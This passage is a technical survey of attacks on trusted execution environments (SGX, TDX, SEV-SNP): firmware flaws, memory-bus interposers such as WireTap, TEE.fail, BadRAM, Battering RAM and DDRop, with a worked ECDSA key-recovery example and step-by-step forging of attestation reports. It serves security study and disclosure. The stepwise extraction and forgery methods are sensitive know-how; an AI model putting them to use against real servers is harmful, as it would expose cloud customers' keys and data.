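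Customers cannot install these fixes themselves. For Fabricked, AMD published the minimum firmware versions that customers should require in an attestation report. An unpatched host cannot easily get around that requirement, because the forgery alters the launch measurement but not the firmware version, which is built into the signing key. For BreakFAST, AMD removed the minimum versions from its bulletin on 24 September 2026 and gave no reason in the revision note. The Staleus advisory lists no minimum versions. Customers can ask their provider whether it has installed the BreakFAST and Staleus fixes, but neither advisory gives a version number to check the answer against.

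Schlüter and colleagues describe a related problem with disclosure. Cloud providers must learn of a flaw before their customers do, so that they can install the fix, but they are also the suspected attackers. With Fabricked, more than four months passed between the first fixes and the public advisory.

The fixes close particular attack routes, and XCA doubts that this approach can succeed. Infinity Fabric's configuration is spread over dozens of components that affect one another, and the team considers it too complex to test exhaustively or verify formally. Mior, which the team describes as a flaw unrelated to Fabricked or its fix, supports that view. Giersfeld and colleagues also recommend deeper changes. One root cause of BreakFAST is that the PSP handles even routine hypervisor requests at its highest privilege. With a lower privilege, a misdirected write would do less harm.

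In a February bulletin, AMD (2026) listed flaws that internal and outside audits had found in its EPYC platforms, including an on-chip debug interface that a privileged attacker could switch on.

### Whether Intel is safer

All five attacks target parts that are specific to AMD's processors. XCA concludes that Staleus does not apply to Intel's TDX because TDX has no separate co-processor as its root of trust. Intel gives board makers signed software for each platform, and trusted code running on the main cores checks how the BIOS has configured the machine. AMD lets board makers program much of the fabric and has the PSP check the result. Intel's arrangement should avoid the mismatch that Fabricked exploits, in which the fabric routes the PSP's requests differently from the cores'.

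But outsiders have also examined AMD's start-up far more closely than Intel's. Schlüter and colleagues considered both vendors but soon gave up on Intel because its checks are proprietary and undocumented. AMD has published source code for the PSP's Zen 4 firmware and for openSIL, its new start-up software, and the researchers relied on both. If AMD had published as little as Intel, they would probably have found fewer flaws, even though AMD's chips would have been no safer.

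Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, studied what a malicious BIOS could do to TDX. According to Schlüter and colleagues, it found no weakness but reported that the lack of specifications and source code had hampered the evaluation. This is some evidence in Intel's favor, though weaker than a clean result from a fully documented review. XCA treats it as an open question whether something like BreakFAST would work on Intel's internal control network, which nobody has fully studied in this respect.

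Outsiders have also found serious problems in the parts of TDX they could examine, such as the flaw Google's review found in the TDX module. In November 2026, *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that Intel had disclosed critical vulnerabilities in TDX software. Intel's design probably avoids the weakness behind these five attacks, but that doesn't show its own start-up checks are sound.

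## Reading secrets from traffic on the memory bus

An attacker who can open a server can place an interposer between the processor and one of its memory modules. A passive interposer copies the electrical signals to a logic analyser, an instrument that records many digital signals at once. The processor encrypts data before sending it to memory, so the recording contains ciphertext, along with the address and time of every read and write.

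Memory addresses cross the bus unencrypted because the memory module has to know which cells to read. Encrypting them would require a decryption circuit in each module, which standard modules lack. The data itself is encrypted, but server SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP encrypt it deterministically, so an attacker can see when a value recurs at the same address. An attack published in 2020 used only the addresses, while two attacks in 2025 used the ciphertext and obtained much more valuable secrets.

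### Recovering documents from addresses

In *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2019) attacked a desktop processor with client SGX. Client SGX's ciphertext changes with every write, so they recorded only the addresses.

The first target was Hunspell, the spell checker in LibreOffice and Chrome, running on a document inside an enclave. Hunspell sorts its dictionary into many short lists. To check a word, it computes which list the word belongs to and searches that list in order until it finds a match. The attacker can download the same dictionary, run the same program and note which memory addresses it accesses for each word. The attacker can then recover the document by comparing these addresses with the recording from the bus.

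Page-fault tracing had already worked on Hunspell, but an interposer distinguishes 64-byte blocks instead of 4-kilobyte pages. It also never interrupts the enclave, so defences that look for unusual interruptions do not detect it.

The main obstacle was the processor's cache. If Hunspell has recently looked up a word, the relevant data are still in the cache, and looking it up again sends nothing over the bus. Lee and colleagues got around this by using the operating system's control over physical memory. A block's physical address determines which part of the cache it can occupy, so they gave the dictionary only pages that compete for the same small part, and its entries kept pushing one another out. In a stronger version, programs on other cores filled that part with their own data.

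The first technique alone recovered 96% of a 10,000-word document in which no word repeated, but at most 21% of *The Wizard of Oz*, where each distinct word appears about 15 times on average. Adding the second technique raised recovery for the novel to 85%, or 95% excluding common words such as "the". The attack slowed Hunspell by up to 36%, a slowdown its owner might attribute to other load on the machine.

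The researchers also attacked Memcached, a program that keeps frequently used data in memory, in a simulated mail server. To find the index in memory, the attacker first sends the victim an email containing a known word and watches which address the server reads. The researchers then recovered 82% of the words the server looked up.

The figures for Hunspell somewhat overstate what a real attacker could recover. When the analysis produced several likely readings of a recording, the researchers chose the one closest to the true document, which a real attacker would not have. They also ran each setting only once, because they had limited access to the analyser, which belonged to the memory maker SK Hynix. The experiment still shows that addresses alone can reveal much of a text. Addresses reveal little about constant-time cryptographic code, however.

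### From $170,000 to under $1,000

Lee and colleagues' 2020 market survey listed one analyser at $170,000, but also listed analysers for rent at $6,500 and $8,000 a month, so a well-funded group could already afford the attack. The poster *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) cites $170,000 as the usual estimate for such an attack and calls it vastly too high. It notes that projects relying on TEEs often argued that physical attacks needed expensive laboratory equipment. The 2025 attacks brought the equipment cost below $1,000, not counting the server or the expertise.

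Lee and colleagues used expensive equipment that could record fast signals continuously, which let them capture all the address traffic for up to 16 seconds. Recording all the ciphertext would have been harder, because the data wires carry about four times as much information as the address wires. The 2025 teams needed only a few blocks of ciphertext, at moments they could choose, so they recorded only those accesses. They also slowed the memory down until old, second-hand analysers could keep up.

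The first of the two attacks was WireTap, by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, dates its disclosure to 30 September 2025. It targeted server SGX on machines with DDR4 memory. According to Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025), the team ran the memory at 1,333 million transfers per second. Modules of this type typically run at 2,133 to 2,666 million. SecurityWeek reported that the researchers extracted the attestation key from Intel's quoting enclave within 45 minutes on a machine with fully trusted status.

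WireTap did not work on the newest TEEs, because TDX and Zen 5 servers use DDR5 memory. On 22 October, Keysight wrote that WireTap did not directly apply to DDR5 or TDX, and reported Intel's position that TDX's optional integrity protection mitigates the underlying flaw. But that protection uses a message authentication code, which only detects altered data, so it does not stop a passive interposer from reading memory traffic.

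Six days later, members of the same group and a colleague from a private company published TEE.fail, the first attack of this kind on DDR5. They tested it on Intel's fifth-generation Xeon processors and AMD's Zen 5. Intel lists its fourth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as affected too. Goodin (2025), in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, calls TEE.fail a "three-minute attack", while the Ethereum forum post says it takes about 15 minutes.

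### Getting the right data onto the observed wires

A server divides its memory among several channels, which are separate sets of wires that carry data in parallel. Intel requires at least eight memory modules to enable SGX or TDX, and each DDR5 module has two channels, so the server has at least 16. The TEE.fail equipment could observe only one channel, and most of an enclave's data would normally travel over the others.

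The host decides which physical pages an enclave receives, so it can also decide which memory channel carries the enclave's data. Chuang and colleagues worked out how physical addresses map to channels, then modified the operating system kernel to place the pages they wanted on the observed channel.

The cache is again an obstacle, because a program that writes an intermediate result and reads it back a moment later normally finds it there, and nothing crosses the bus. The attacker therefore uses page faults to pause the enclave at the right point and flushes the result from the cache. When the enclave resumes and reads the value, the processor must fetch it from the memory module, and its ciphertext passes through the interposer. The pause also lets the attacker synchronise the recording with the enclave's progress.

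The attacker still has to find out what the ciphertext stands for. He, in *From WireTap to TEE.fail*, explains how the researchers did this on SGX. A first test with their own enclave confirmed that the encryption was deterministic. All enclaves on an SGX machine share one memory encryption key, so an attacker can compile a dictionary:

1. The attacker runs an enclave of its own, which writes each candidate value in turn to a chosen physical address.
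2. The interposer records the ciphertext of each value.
3. The operating system arranges for the target enclave to keep its secret value at the same physical address.
4. When the target's ciphertext crosses the bus, the attacker looks it up in the dictionary.

This method works only if the list of candidates is short. A private key is a random number with far too many possible values to list, so the attacker needs a calculation that handles a secret in small pieces. ECDSA, the signature scheme that Intel uses for attestation, contains such a calculation.

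### Why one signature suffices

An ECDSA signer multiplies a public point G on an elliptic curve by the secret nonce k, which means adding k copies of G together using the curve's addition rule. The signer derives r, the first half of the public signature, from the resulting point. Recovering k from that point is infeasible.

k is too large for any computer to carry out the additions one by one. Many libraries instead use fixed-window multiplication, which processes k a few bits at a time. The program first prepares a table of small multiples of G. For each group of bits, it doubles the running total once per bit, then adds the table entry for that group.

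Suppose k is 5, or 0101 in binary, and the program takes two bits at a time. Its table contains 0, G, 2G and 3G. The first group is 01, so the program selects G and doubles it twice to get 4G. The second group is also 01, so it selects G again and adds it to get 5G. If the program puts the selected entry in the same memory location each time, the interposer records the same ciphertext twice. The attacker looks this ciphertext up in the dictionary and finds that it encrypts G, so both groups are 01 and k is 0101, or 5.

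According to He, Intel's library works in much the same way but takes five bits at a time and also uses negative multiples. Each piece of k becomes a number between −16 and 16, so the dictionary needs only 33 entries. A 256-bit nonce has about 52 pieces, and the attacker reads them one after another. If the recording misses one, the attacker can try all 33 possibilities and check which resulting private key matches the public key.

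The library's constant-time code protects against page-fault tracing, branch counters and the address-based attack of 2020, but not against an attacker who can compare ciphertexts.

Once the attacker knows k, the private key d follows from the same signing equation that the TDXdown attack exploited:

s = k⁻¹(h + r·d) mod n

Multiplying by k, subtracting the message hash h and dividing by r gives

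d = r⁻¹(s·k − h) mod n

A toy example uses n = 19, d = 7, k = 5, r = 3 and h = 4. On a real curve, k would determine r, but here r is chosen independently.

1. The signer computes h + r·d = 4 + 21 = 25, which leaves 6 on division by 19. The inverse of 5 is 4, because 5 × 4 = 20 leaves 1. So s is 4 × 6 = 24, which leaves 5.
2. The signer publishes r = 3 and s = 5.
3. The attacker has learned from the bus that k = 5, and computes s·k − h = 25 − 4 = 21, which leaves 2.
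4. The inverse of 3 is 13, because 3 × 13 = 39 leaves 1. Multiplying gives 13 × 2 = 26, which leaves 7, the private key.

The attacker can easily obtain the other numbers. On server SGX, a quote contains r and s and leaves the machine unencrypted, and the attacker can compute h from the signed report. Whoever runs the machine can also request a quote at a convenient time.

The TDXdown attack needed many signatures, but the interposer recovers the whole nonce k from a single one, so drawing a new nonce for each signature does not protect ECDSA.

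### What TEE.fail extracted

WireTap extracted the attestation key from the quoting enclave. On the DDR5 machines, Chuang and colleagues attacked the Provisioning Certification Enclave, which is one step higher in Intel's chain. By observing a signing operation, they recovered its Provisioning Certification Key (PCK) from a machine that Intel's attestation rated "UpToDate", its highest status. That status reflects the platform's firmware and configuration, so an interposer does not change it.

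With the PCK, the researchers could certify attestation keys they had generated outside any quoting enclave, and use them to sign any SGX or TDX report on any computer. This was the first complete extraction of an attestation key for a TDX system in fully trusted status. Because TDX attestation depends on an SGX enclave, they did not have to read a trust domain's memory. They then used forged attestations against several deployed systems and passed Nvidia's GPU attestation with a report from another computer.

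Their second extraction bypassed attestation and targeted Secret Network, a blockchain that runs contracts on encrypted data inside SGX enclaves. All the computers that validate its transactions share one master key. The researchers could have used the stolen PCK to pose as a legitimate node, but instead they read a node's private key directly from the Secret Network enclave and used it to obtain the master key. Better protection for Intel's signing enclaves would therefore not have prevented this attack.

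The private key was for ECDH, a method by which two parties agree on a shared secret. ECDH multiplies a curve point by the private key itself rather than by a nonce, so an attacker who reads the pieces of that multiplier from the bus can assemble the private key without solving a further equation.

The third target was a CVM on a Zen 5 server with ciphertext hiding. The researchers extracted signing keys from OpenSSL's constant-time implementation of ECDSA. Ciphertext hiding did not prevent this because it restricts only the hypervisor's reads. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) confirms that the attack compromised the confidentiality of encrypted data.

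Each CVM has its own encryption key, so a dictionary made in the attacker's virtual machine would not match the victim's ciphertext. The attacker instead has to find values that recur in the victim's own traffic, as the earlier software attacks did.

Sakurai notes that a physical attacker can extract the attestation key from Intel machines and forge reports. On AMD hardware, however, TEE.fail recovered a customer's keys from a CVM but not the key the PSP uses to sign reports.

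### What limits a passive attack

The attacker needs physical access to the particular server. In the 2020 attack, the researchers installed the interposer before the machine started, and server memory generally cannot be replaced while a machine is running. An intruder in a data centre would therefore have to shut the server down. That would erase the memory of any CVM running on it, so the attacker could only target programs that started afterwards, or keys that the platform can recover after a restart. An unexplained shutdown might also attract attention.

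The equipment is not hard to conceal, and an attacker who has the server at home does not need to conceal it. Goodin reports that the researchers built one version that fits into a 17-inch briefcase, and that they did not need to reconnect it once they had the keys.

The attacker needs both physical access and control of the kernel or hypervisor, which is used to choose the physical pages, pause the victim and flush the cache. A cloud operator has both. A technician who can open the server but not change its software would need an accomplice or a second attack to gain that control.

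Slowing the memory also slows the machine, which a customer who measures performance might notice. The attack needs slower memory partly because the equipment is cheap. The analyser that Lee and colleagues used recorded addresses at 1,066 MHz on a bus with a maximum of 1,200 MHz. An attacker with more money might therefore not have to slow DDR5 memory as much, although the faster memory and larger volume of data would make this harder than it was in 2020.

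A passive interposer also cannot change the traffic on the bus, so an attacker using one cannot overwrite a measurement, switch on debugging or make a program accept a wrong password. Goodin writes that an attacker could use copied ciphertext in replay attacks, but that requires equipment that can put old data back on the bus or redirect an access.

The attack also cannot decrypt arbitrary memory. It can identify a value only if the value comes from a short list of candidates or recurs in a revealing pattern. Intel describes the method as reading "low entropy data", meaning data with few likely values. The ciphertext of a long stretch of unpredictable data matches nothing in the dictionary. The attacker can still get such data indirectly, by using a stolen key to unlock another copy or a forged attestation to trick the owner into sending one.

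## Making memory return old or misplaced data

A passive interposer copies memory traffic without changing the data the protected program receives. An attacker who can also change what the memory returns can make the program malfunction or make the hardware sign a false attestation. Between December 2024 and September 2026, overlapping teams published three such attacks: BadRAM, Battering RAM and DDRop. Battering RAM bypasses the defence against BadRAM, and DDRop works on newer memory where Battering RAM does not.

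### Why old data still decrypts

To read a 16-byte block, the memory controller reverses the encryption formula used by server SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP:

P = D(C ⊕ T) ⊕ T

C is the ciphertext in memory, D is AES decryption under the secret key, and T is the tweak, which comes from the block's address. The formula does not depend on when the processor wrote the block, so as long as the key stays the same, an old ciphertext put back at its original address decrypts to its old plaintext. Putting an old ciphertext back is called replay.

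Suppose a program erases a key after ten wrong PINs and keeps the count of wrong guesses in encrypted memory. The host copies the encrypted block that holds the count while the count is 0, lets an attacker try nine PINs, and then writes the copy back. The program reads 0 and allows nine more guesses. By repeating this, the attacker can try every PIN without learning the memory encryption key.

A ciphertext moved to a different address decrypts to noise, because the tweak no longer matches. An attacker can still use the noise, because a yes-or-no setting in the block will read as "yes" about half the time. Fabricked switched on debugging this way.

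*Parma* (2023), a paper on running containers in SEV-SNP machines, calls memory encryption necessary but not sufficient against this kind of manipulation. Wilke notes that in AMD's earlier versions of SEV, the hypervisor could write directly to a guest's encrypted memory, and several attacks exploited this. SEV-SNP relies solely on access checks to stop such writes, so an attacker who gets around the checks can write to that memory again.

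Aliasing, in which two addresses lead to the same memory cell, is one way around the processor's access checks. The RMP and the TDX module prevent a hypervisor from creating an alias by mapping two guest pages to one physical page. The attacks below create the alias one level lower, between the physical address the processor sends and the cell the memory module selects. The processor checks only the address and cannot detect which cell the module uses.

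### BadRAM

Since the late 1990s, memory modules have carried a small chip, the SPD chip, that records the module's size, speed and configuration. The processor reads this information when the computer starts. In *BadRAM*, De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues (2025) changed the recorded size so that the module appeared larger than it was.

For example, a module might have eight cells, numbered 000 to 111 in binary, but an SPD chip that reports sixteen. The processor then uses four-bit addresses, from 0000 to 1111. The module has no circuit for the extra first bit, so 0101 and 1101 both lead to cell 101. The RMP, however, has a separate entry for each address. If a CVM owns 0101 and the hypervisor owns 1101, the RMP allows the hypervisor to write to 1101, which overwrites the CVM's data.

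On a real server, the memory controller spreads neighbouring addresses across several modules, so the attacker has to search for pairs of addresses that map to the same memory location. One way is to write a marker to one address and look for another address where it appears. The two addresses have separate entries in the processor's cache, so the attacker has to flush the cache to make each change reach memory.

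The hypervisor can now copy a CVM's ciphertext and put it back later. De Meulemeester and colleagues used this against attestation:

1. The host starts the software that the customer expects and copies the ciphertext of its launch measurement from the guest context page.
2. The host starts a version with a back door and uses the same physical location for its guest context page. The location matters because the old ciphertext would decrypt to noise anywhere else. The PSP stores a different measurement, which would fail the customer's check.
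3. Through the alias, the host writes the old ciphertext over the new one.
4. When the guest requests a report, the PSP decrypts the expected measurement and signs it.

Fabricked later forged reports in much the same way, but gained write access by corrupting the RMP instead of creating an alias. Creating an alias also lets an attacker interfere with the memory mappings that the RMP is supposed to protect, SecurityWeek reported.

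The equipment cost about $10, and the attacker needed only brief access to the module. Some manufacturers also leave the SPD chip unlocked, so software on the computer can rewrite it. Eclypsium's *BadRAM-ifications* points out that the attack may need no physical access on a server with such modules. *A Script, a RAM Chip, and Windows 11’s Toughest Defenses Fall* (August 2026) reports that researchers at two British universities turned off protections in Windows 11 by using only a script to make memory modules misreport themselves. That work concerned ordinary desktops and laptops, but it suggests that unlocked chips are a practical problem.

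### Why BadRAM failed against Intel's servers

Intel had considered aliasing when it removed the checksum tree from SGX. Johnson and colleagues distinguish two kinds of aliasing. In "outside-in" aliasing, an address outside the protected range maps to a cell inside it, as in the BadRAM attack on AMD. The ownership bit on each memory block prevents this. If an enclave reads a block that outside software has written, the processor treats the mismatch as an attack and disables SGX.

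In "inside-in" aliasing, both addresses lie within the protected range. Enclaves are allowed to write through either address, so the ownership bit can't be used to detect the alias. Only the firmware's check at start-up can find such pairs.

TDX has the same two protections. *Rogue Memory*, the researchers' summary of BadRAM, says they stop the attack on both server SGX and TDX. On Intel's processors, aliasing revealed at most where a protected program was writing, according to heise online's *BadRAM*. Wilke thinks CCA, Arm's technology for confidential virtual machines, may be vulnerable, because it also relies on access checks to protect memory that the encryption does not authenticate.

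AMD assigned the flaw CVE-2024-21944 and released firmware that checks the memory configuration at start-up. AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* also recommends good physical security and memory modules with a locked SPD chip. Customers can see in the attestation report whether the host has deployed the fix. The affected products include the processors codenamed Siena, which use DDR5, so BadRAM was not confined to older memory.

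Firmware that tests for aliases at start-up, before any CVM starts, will find those created by BadRAM. The SPD chip already holds the false size when the processor first reads it, and the aliases remain for as long as the machine runs.

### Battering RAM

The check would miss an alias that appears only after it finishes. In autumn 2025, researchers from the same group published Battering RAM, an attack that creates aliases on demand. KU Leuven, the university that led the work, says the custom hardware costs less than 50 euros.

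The hardware is an interposer that sits between the processor and a DDR4 memory module. On DDR4, individual wires carry individual address bits. While the server starts, the interposer passes every signal through unchanged, so each address leads to its own cell and the firmware's test succeeds. Later, the attacker uses software to flip a switch on the interposer, which then begins to alter an address bit on the way to the module. For example, if it holds the first bit at 0, 101 and 001 both lead to cell 001. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the interposer can redirect protected addresses to locations the attacker controls, letting the attacker corrupt or replay encrypted memory.

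Both addresses belong to real memory, unlike in BadRAM. While the switch is on, accesses to cell 101 go to the wrong place, so any program that needs the data there would malfunction. The attacker therefore benefits from being able to turn the alias on only briefly.

**On server SGX**, the attack gave access to enclave memory in plaintext because all enclaves on a machine share one encryption key, which also allowed WireTap to build its dictionary. If the operating system reassigns a physical page from a victim's enclave to the attacker's, the victim's old ciphertext would still decrypt correctly. Normally, the processor first overwrites the page with the new enclave's contents. With the interposer, an attacker can send those writes elsewhere, or put a recorded ciphertext back afterwards, and then have its own enclave read the page. The ownership bit does not prevent this, because only enclaves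 have written to the block. Johnson and colleagues call this inside-in aliasing, and nothing checks for it after start-up.

Plaintext access gives an attacker much more than a passive interposer can. The processor itself decrypts the data, so the attacker can read a random 256-bit key as easily as a line of text.

On SEV-SNP, every CVM has its own key, so an attacker's virtual machine cannot decrypt a victim's ciphertext in this way. The attacker can still replay a CVM's old data to the same CVM, or an old launch measurement to the PSP. Battering RAM used such replay to defeat SEV-SNP's attestation again, on servers that had AMD's fix for BadRAM. Checking the attestation report for that fix would not have protected a customer, because the start-up check had run and found nothing wrong.

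SecurityWeek reported that neither Intel nor AMD was concerned about the attack, because it requires physical access. Intel described it as specific to third-generation Xeon servers with DDR4 memory. TDX servers use DDR5, and the researchers did not break TDX. Intel added that the cryptographic integrity mode on its newer Xeon processors can further protect against aliasing.

Holding an address wire at a fixed value is impractical on DDR5, which sends commands and addresses in several steps over a smaller set of shared wires. A wire that carries an address bit at one moment carries part of a command at another, so fixing its value would corrupt both. For about a year, the only published interposer attacks on DDR5 were passive.

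### DDRop

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) showed that an attacker can use an interposer to make the memory module discard selected writes, without redirecting any addresses. The processor receives no sign that the writes were lost.

DDRop exploits DDR5's error detection. With each command, the processor sends a parity bit that makes the total number of ones even. The command 1011 contains three ones, for example, so its parity bit is 1. If interference on the wires changes one bit, the total becomes odd, so the module ignores the command and raises an alert on a separate wire to let the processor respond. DDRop deliberately causes such an error and blocks the alert. The module discards the write, the cell keeps its old contents, and the processor carries on as if the write had succeeded.

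DDRop discards new data on its way to the memory module, after the processor has handled it correctly. The old ciphertext stays at the right address, encrypted under the right key, so it decrypts without error. The attacker can therefore replay old data without writing anything. CacheWarp had a similar effect, but it discarded the data inside the processor, where AMD could change the behavior with microcode.

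The interposer costs $159 to build, not counting labour and development. De Meulemeester and colleagues report that it takes minutes to install and, unlike the TEE.fail equipment, runs at DDR5's full speed. The attacker also controls the hypervisor and BIOS, and can use the hypervisor to place the target data on the module with the interposer.

### Taking over TDX's page tables

The most serious results concern TDX. DDRop is the first interposer attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system, according to its researchers, as reported in The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026).

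The hypervisor can change a trust domain's private page table only by asking the TDX module, which encrypts the table under that trust domain's key. The attack turns one of these requests against the module:

1. The attacker starts a trust domain of its own and prepares a page of physical memory. The page contains ciphertext that, under this trust domain's key, decrypts to page table entries of the attacker's choice. The trust domain can produce such ciphertext by writing the entries as ordinary data.
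2. As the host, the attacker asks the TDX module to add this page to the trust domain's secure page table. The module writes empty entries over the whole page, so that nothing from its previous use remains.
3. The interposer drops these writes. The module receives no error and puts the page into service.
4. When the attacker's trust domain next uses an address that this part of the table covers, the processor follows the prepared entries.

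The entries can point to any physical address, including memory that belongs to other trust domains and the structures where the TDX module stores their settings. The module normally blocks such mappings, but it does not detect these entries because it treats them as erased. De Meulemeester and colleagues describe the method as fully deterministic, so the attacker does not have to win a race or repeat the attempt.

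These attacks do not require a bug in the victim's software, and hardening that software would not help.

### Logical and cryptographic integrity

What the attacker can do with these mappings depends on which of two integrity modes the server uses.

**Logical integrity**, the default, relies on the single ownership bit for each 64-byte block. The bit records whether a block belongs to a trust domain, but not which one. When one trust domain writes to another's memory, the bit still has the expected value, so the processor accepts the block.

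**Cryptographic integrity** adds the 28-bit message authentication code (MAC). If the attacker's trust domain writes a block under its own key, the block fails the MAC check when the processor reads it under the victim's key. This prevents tampering between trust domains with different keys.

Neither mode detects a dropped write, because the old data and the old MAC stay in memory together and still match. The prepared page table entries therefore pass the check, and the attacker's trust domain can reach any physical address. Cryptographic integrity limits only what the trust domain can change there.

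#### Switching a victim into debug mode

Each trust domain has a control structure in encrypted memory, and one bit in that structure permits debugging. If the bit is on, the hypervisor can read the trust domain's memory in plaintext through the TDX module. The bit is off on production machines.

Under logical integrity, the attacker's trust domain can overwrite the block that holds the victim's debug bit. As in Fabricked, the attacker cannot choose the result without the victim's key. Each attempt has a 50% chance of turning the bit on, so the chance that ten attempts all fail is 1 in 1,024.

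Once the bit is on, the hypervisor copies the victim's memory in plaintext and then restores the original ciphertext of the control structure. Restoring it does not require the victim's key either. Let Eₐ, Dₐ and Tₐ be encryption, decryption and the tweak as they apply to the attacker's trust domain. Reading the victim's ciphertext C gives the noise

N = Dₐ(C ⊕ Tₐ) ⊕ Tₐ

and writing N back to the same address gives

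Eₐ(N ⊕ Tₐ) ⊕ Tₐ = C

which is the original ciphertext, bit for bit. The victim continues to run and its attestation status does not change, so neither the victim nor its owner has a reason to suspect anything.

This attack fails under cryptographic integrity because the block the attacker overwrites no longer carries a MAC that is valid for the victim. The Hacker News also reports that the researchers demonstrated reads of a victim's private memory only under logical integrity.

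#### Forging a launch measurement

In the second attack, the attacker runs a trust domain that contains a back door and wants a remote customer to mistake it for a trustworthy one. This attack does not interfere with other customers' machines.

The trust domain's control structure also contains its launch measurement. The TDX module encrypts this structure with that trust domain's own key, so the attacker's trust domain can read and write its control structure in plaintext through the prepared page table entries. It replaces its launch measurement with that of the legitimate software and requests an attestation report. The TDX module issues a valid report with the false measurement.

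Cryptographic integrity does not prevent an attacker from replacing the measurement, because the attacker's trust domain writes the new measurement under the correct key and the processor computes a correct MAC for it. The attacker can choose the exact value.

Turning on cryptographic integrity protects a customer's running trust domain from the debug attack, but it does much less for a customer who is deciding whether to send secrets to a machine. The attacker can direct that customer to the trust domain with the back door, whose report looks correct, and receive the secrets. The host can often do this because it starts the machines and controls their network. The attack does not reveal a signing key, however, so every forged report must come from a server with an interposer in it.

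### The effect on server SGX and SEV-SNP

DDRop also makes server SGX and SEV-SNP, which lack freshness too, accept stale data on DDR5 machines.

The attack uses the commands that let a hypervisor move protected memory. The hypervisor moves a guest's page to a physical location that still holds an older version of that page, encrypted under the same key. If the interposer drops the writes that should fill the new location, the guest continues with the older version. Because the hypervisor can choose the page and the moment, the attack is far more useful than dropping writes at random.

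De Meulemeester and colleagues claim less for these platforms than for TDX. They report interference with protected virtual machines on AMD, but forged attestation reports only on TDX. The TDX attack does not carry over directly to SEV-SNP, because SEV-SNP relies on the RMP instead of protected page tables.

### How the three attacks compare

| | BadRAM | Battering RAM | DDRop |
|---|---|---|---|
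| Made public | December 2024 | Autumn 2025 | September 2026 |
| Memory type | DDR4 and DDR5 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| Equipment cost | About $10 | About $50 | $159 |
| Physical access | Brief access to a module, or none if its SPD chip is unlocked | One visit to install an interposer | One visit to install an interposer |
| Targets | SEV-SNP | Server SGX, SEV-SNP | TDX, server SGX, SEV-SNP |
| Guarantee broken | Integrity and attestation | Confidentiality on SGX, attestation on SEV-SNP | Integrity on all three; also confidentiality (default mode) and attestation on TDX |
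| Defence bypassed | The RMP's check on writes | Alias checks at start-up | DDR5's obstacles to aliasing, and the TDX module's control of page tables |

The equipment became more expensive with each attack, but even $159 is negligible beside the price of a server. The skill required was a bigger obstacle, which the DDRop team has reduced by publishing its board designs and firmware. All three attacks also require control of the host's software. An attacker with that control needs physical access to the machine only once and can do the rest remotely. De Meulemeester and colleagues suggest that an insider at the data centre could install the interposer, someone could add it while the server is in transit, or a government could compel access.

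Firmware could stop BadRAM by checking for memory aliases when the server starts, because they already exist by then. Battering RAM and DDRop behave like ordinary wiring until the attacker activates them, so a startup check cannot find them. Preventing replay in general would require memory protection with freshness checks, which client SGX once had.

The attacks also leave different evidence in the server, which a remote customer cannot inspect. A technician who opens the server could notice an interposer, because it is an extra circuit board. A memory module altered for BadRAM has no added parts, and only the data in its SPD chip is wrong.

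## What a stolen attestation key allows and how trust is restored

An attacker who copies a server's attestation key can get data that customers have not yet sent anywhere, in addition to the data exposed by reading that server's memory. The key lets the attacker sign reports for unprotected software on any computer, and customers who trust those reports then send their secrets to that software.

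### How a forged report works

Suppose a customer releases a disk key only to a CVM with a particular launch measurement. An attacker with a stolen Intel key could obtain the disk key as follows:

1. The attacker runs the customer's software in an ordinary virtual machine, whose memory the attacker can read.
2. When the customer asks for a report, the attacker writes one with the expected measurement, current version numbers, the customer's random number and a hash of the attacker's own public key.
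3. The attacker signs the report. The certificates lead back to Intel's root, so all of the customer's checks succeed.
4. The customer opens an encrypted connection and sends the disk key, which arrives in unprotected memory.

Anyone with a stolen attestation key can sign a report with any contents. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that the TEE.fail team forged a TDX quote with nonsensical measurements, and it still verified as "UpToDate". A customer who compared the measurements with expected values would have rejected that quote, but a forger can just as easily copy in the expected values.

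The attacker must also get the customer to connect to the wrong machine, which a cloud company can easily do. This is even easier on some blockchain networks, because they admit any computer with a valid attestation. If every admitted computer receives the same master key, one forged attestation can expose all the network's users.

### Demonstrations on deployed systems

The WireTap team tested forged SGX quotes against several blockchain networks, including Phala and Secret, which run smart contracts (programs stored on a blockchain) on encrypted data. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the researchers forged quotes with their own quoting enclave and obtained the keys that encrypt contract data, which were enough to decrypt contracts across each network. On Secret, they joined the test network and received its "consensus seed", the network's master secret.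 This showed that the admission process could fail, but that seed did not protect real users' data.

Crust is a storage network whose nodes must prove that they hold the files assigned to them. The researchers faked these proofs with a stolen key and a modified enclave. This attack broke integrity, since a node could pass as storing files it did not hold, whereas the attacks on Phala and Secret broke confidentiality.

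In TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues extended the forgeries to TDX. One target was BuilderNet, which assembles blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain. BuilderNet uses TDX to hide pending transactions from the people who operate its machines, because someone who sees a large pending purchase can buy first and profit when the price rises, a practice called frontrunning. The researchers showed that a malicious operator could extract configuration secrets and frontrun users without detection.

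The researchers did this in a laboratory on a non-production copy of BuilderNet. Flashbots, which works on BuilderNet, replied that the live network accepts only operators in approved cloud environments and checks their IP addresses as well as their attestations. The live network was better protected than the copy because of the cloud companies' physical security and the list of permitted addresses, since TDX attestation alone would not have kept a forger out.

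Chuang and colleagues also attacked dstack, Phala's toolkit for running ordinary software containers in TDX. They ran two applications without TEE protection, a tool for hosting Jupyter notebooks and a front end for a language model, and both still passed attestation, including Nvidia's check of the GPU. They conclude that every application relying on dstack loses its guarantees, because the forgery happens in a layer below the application.

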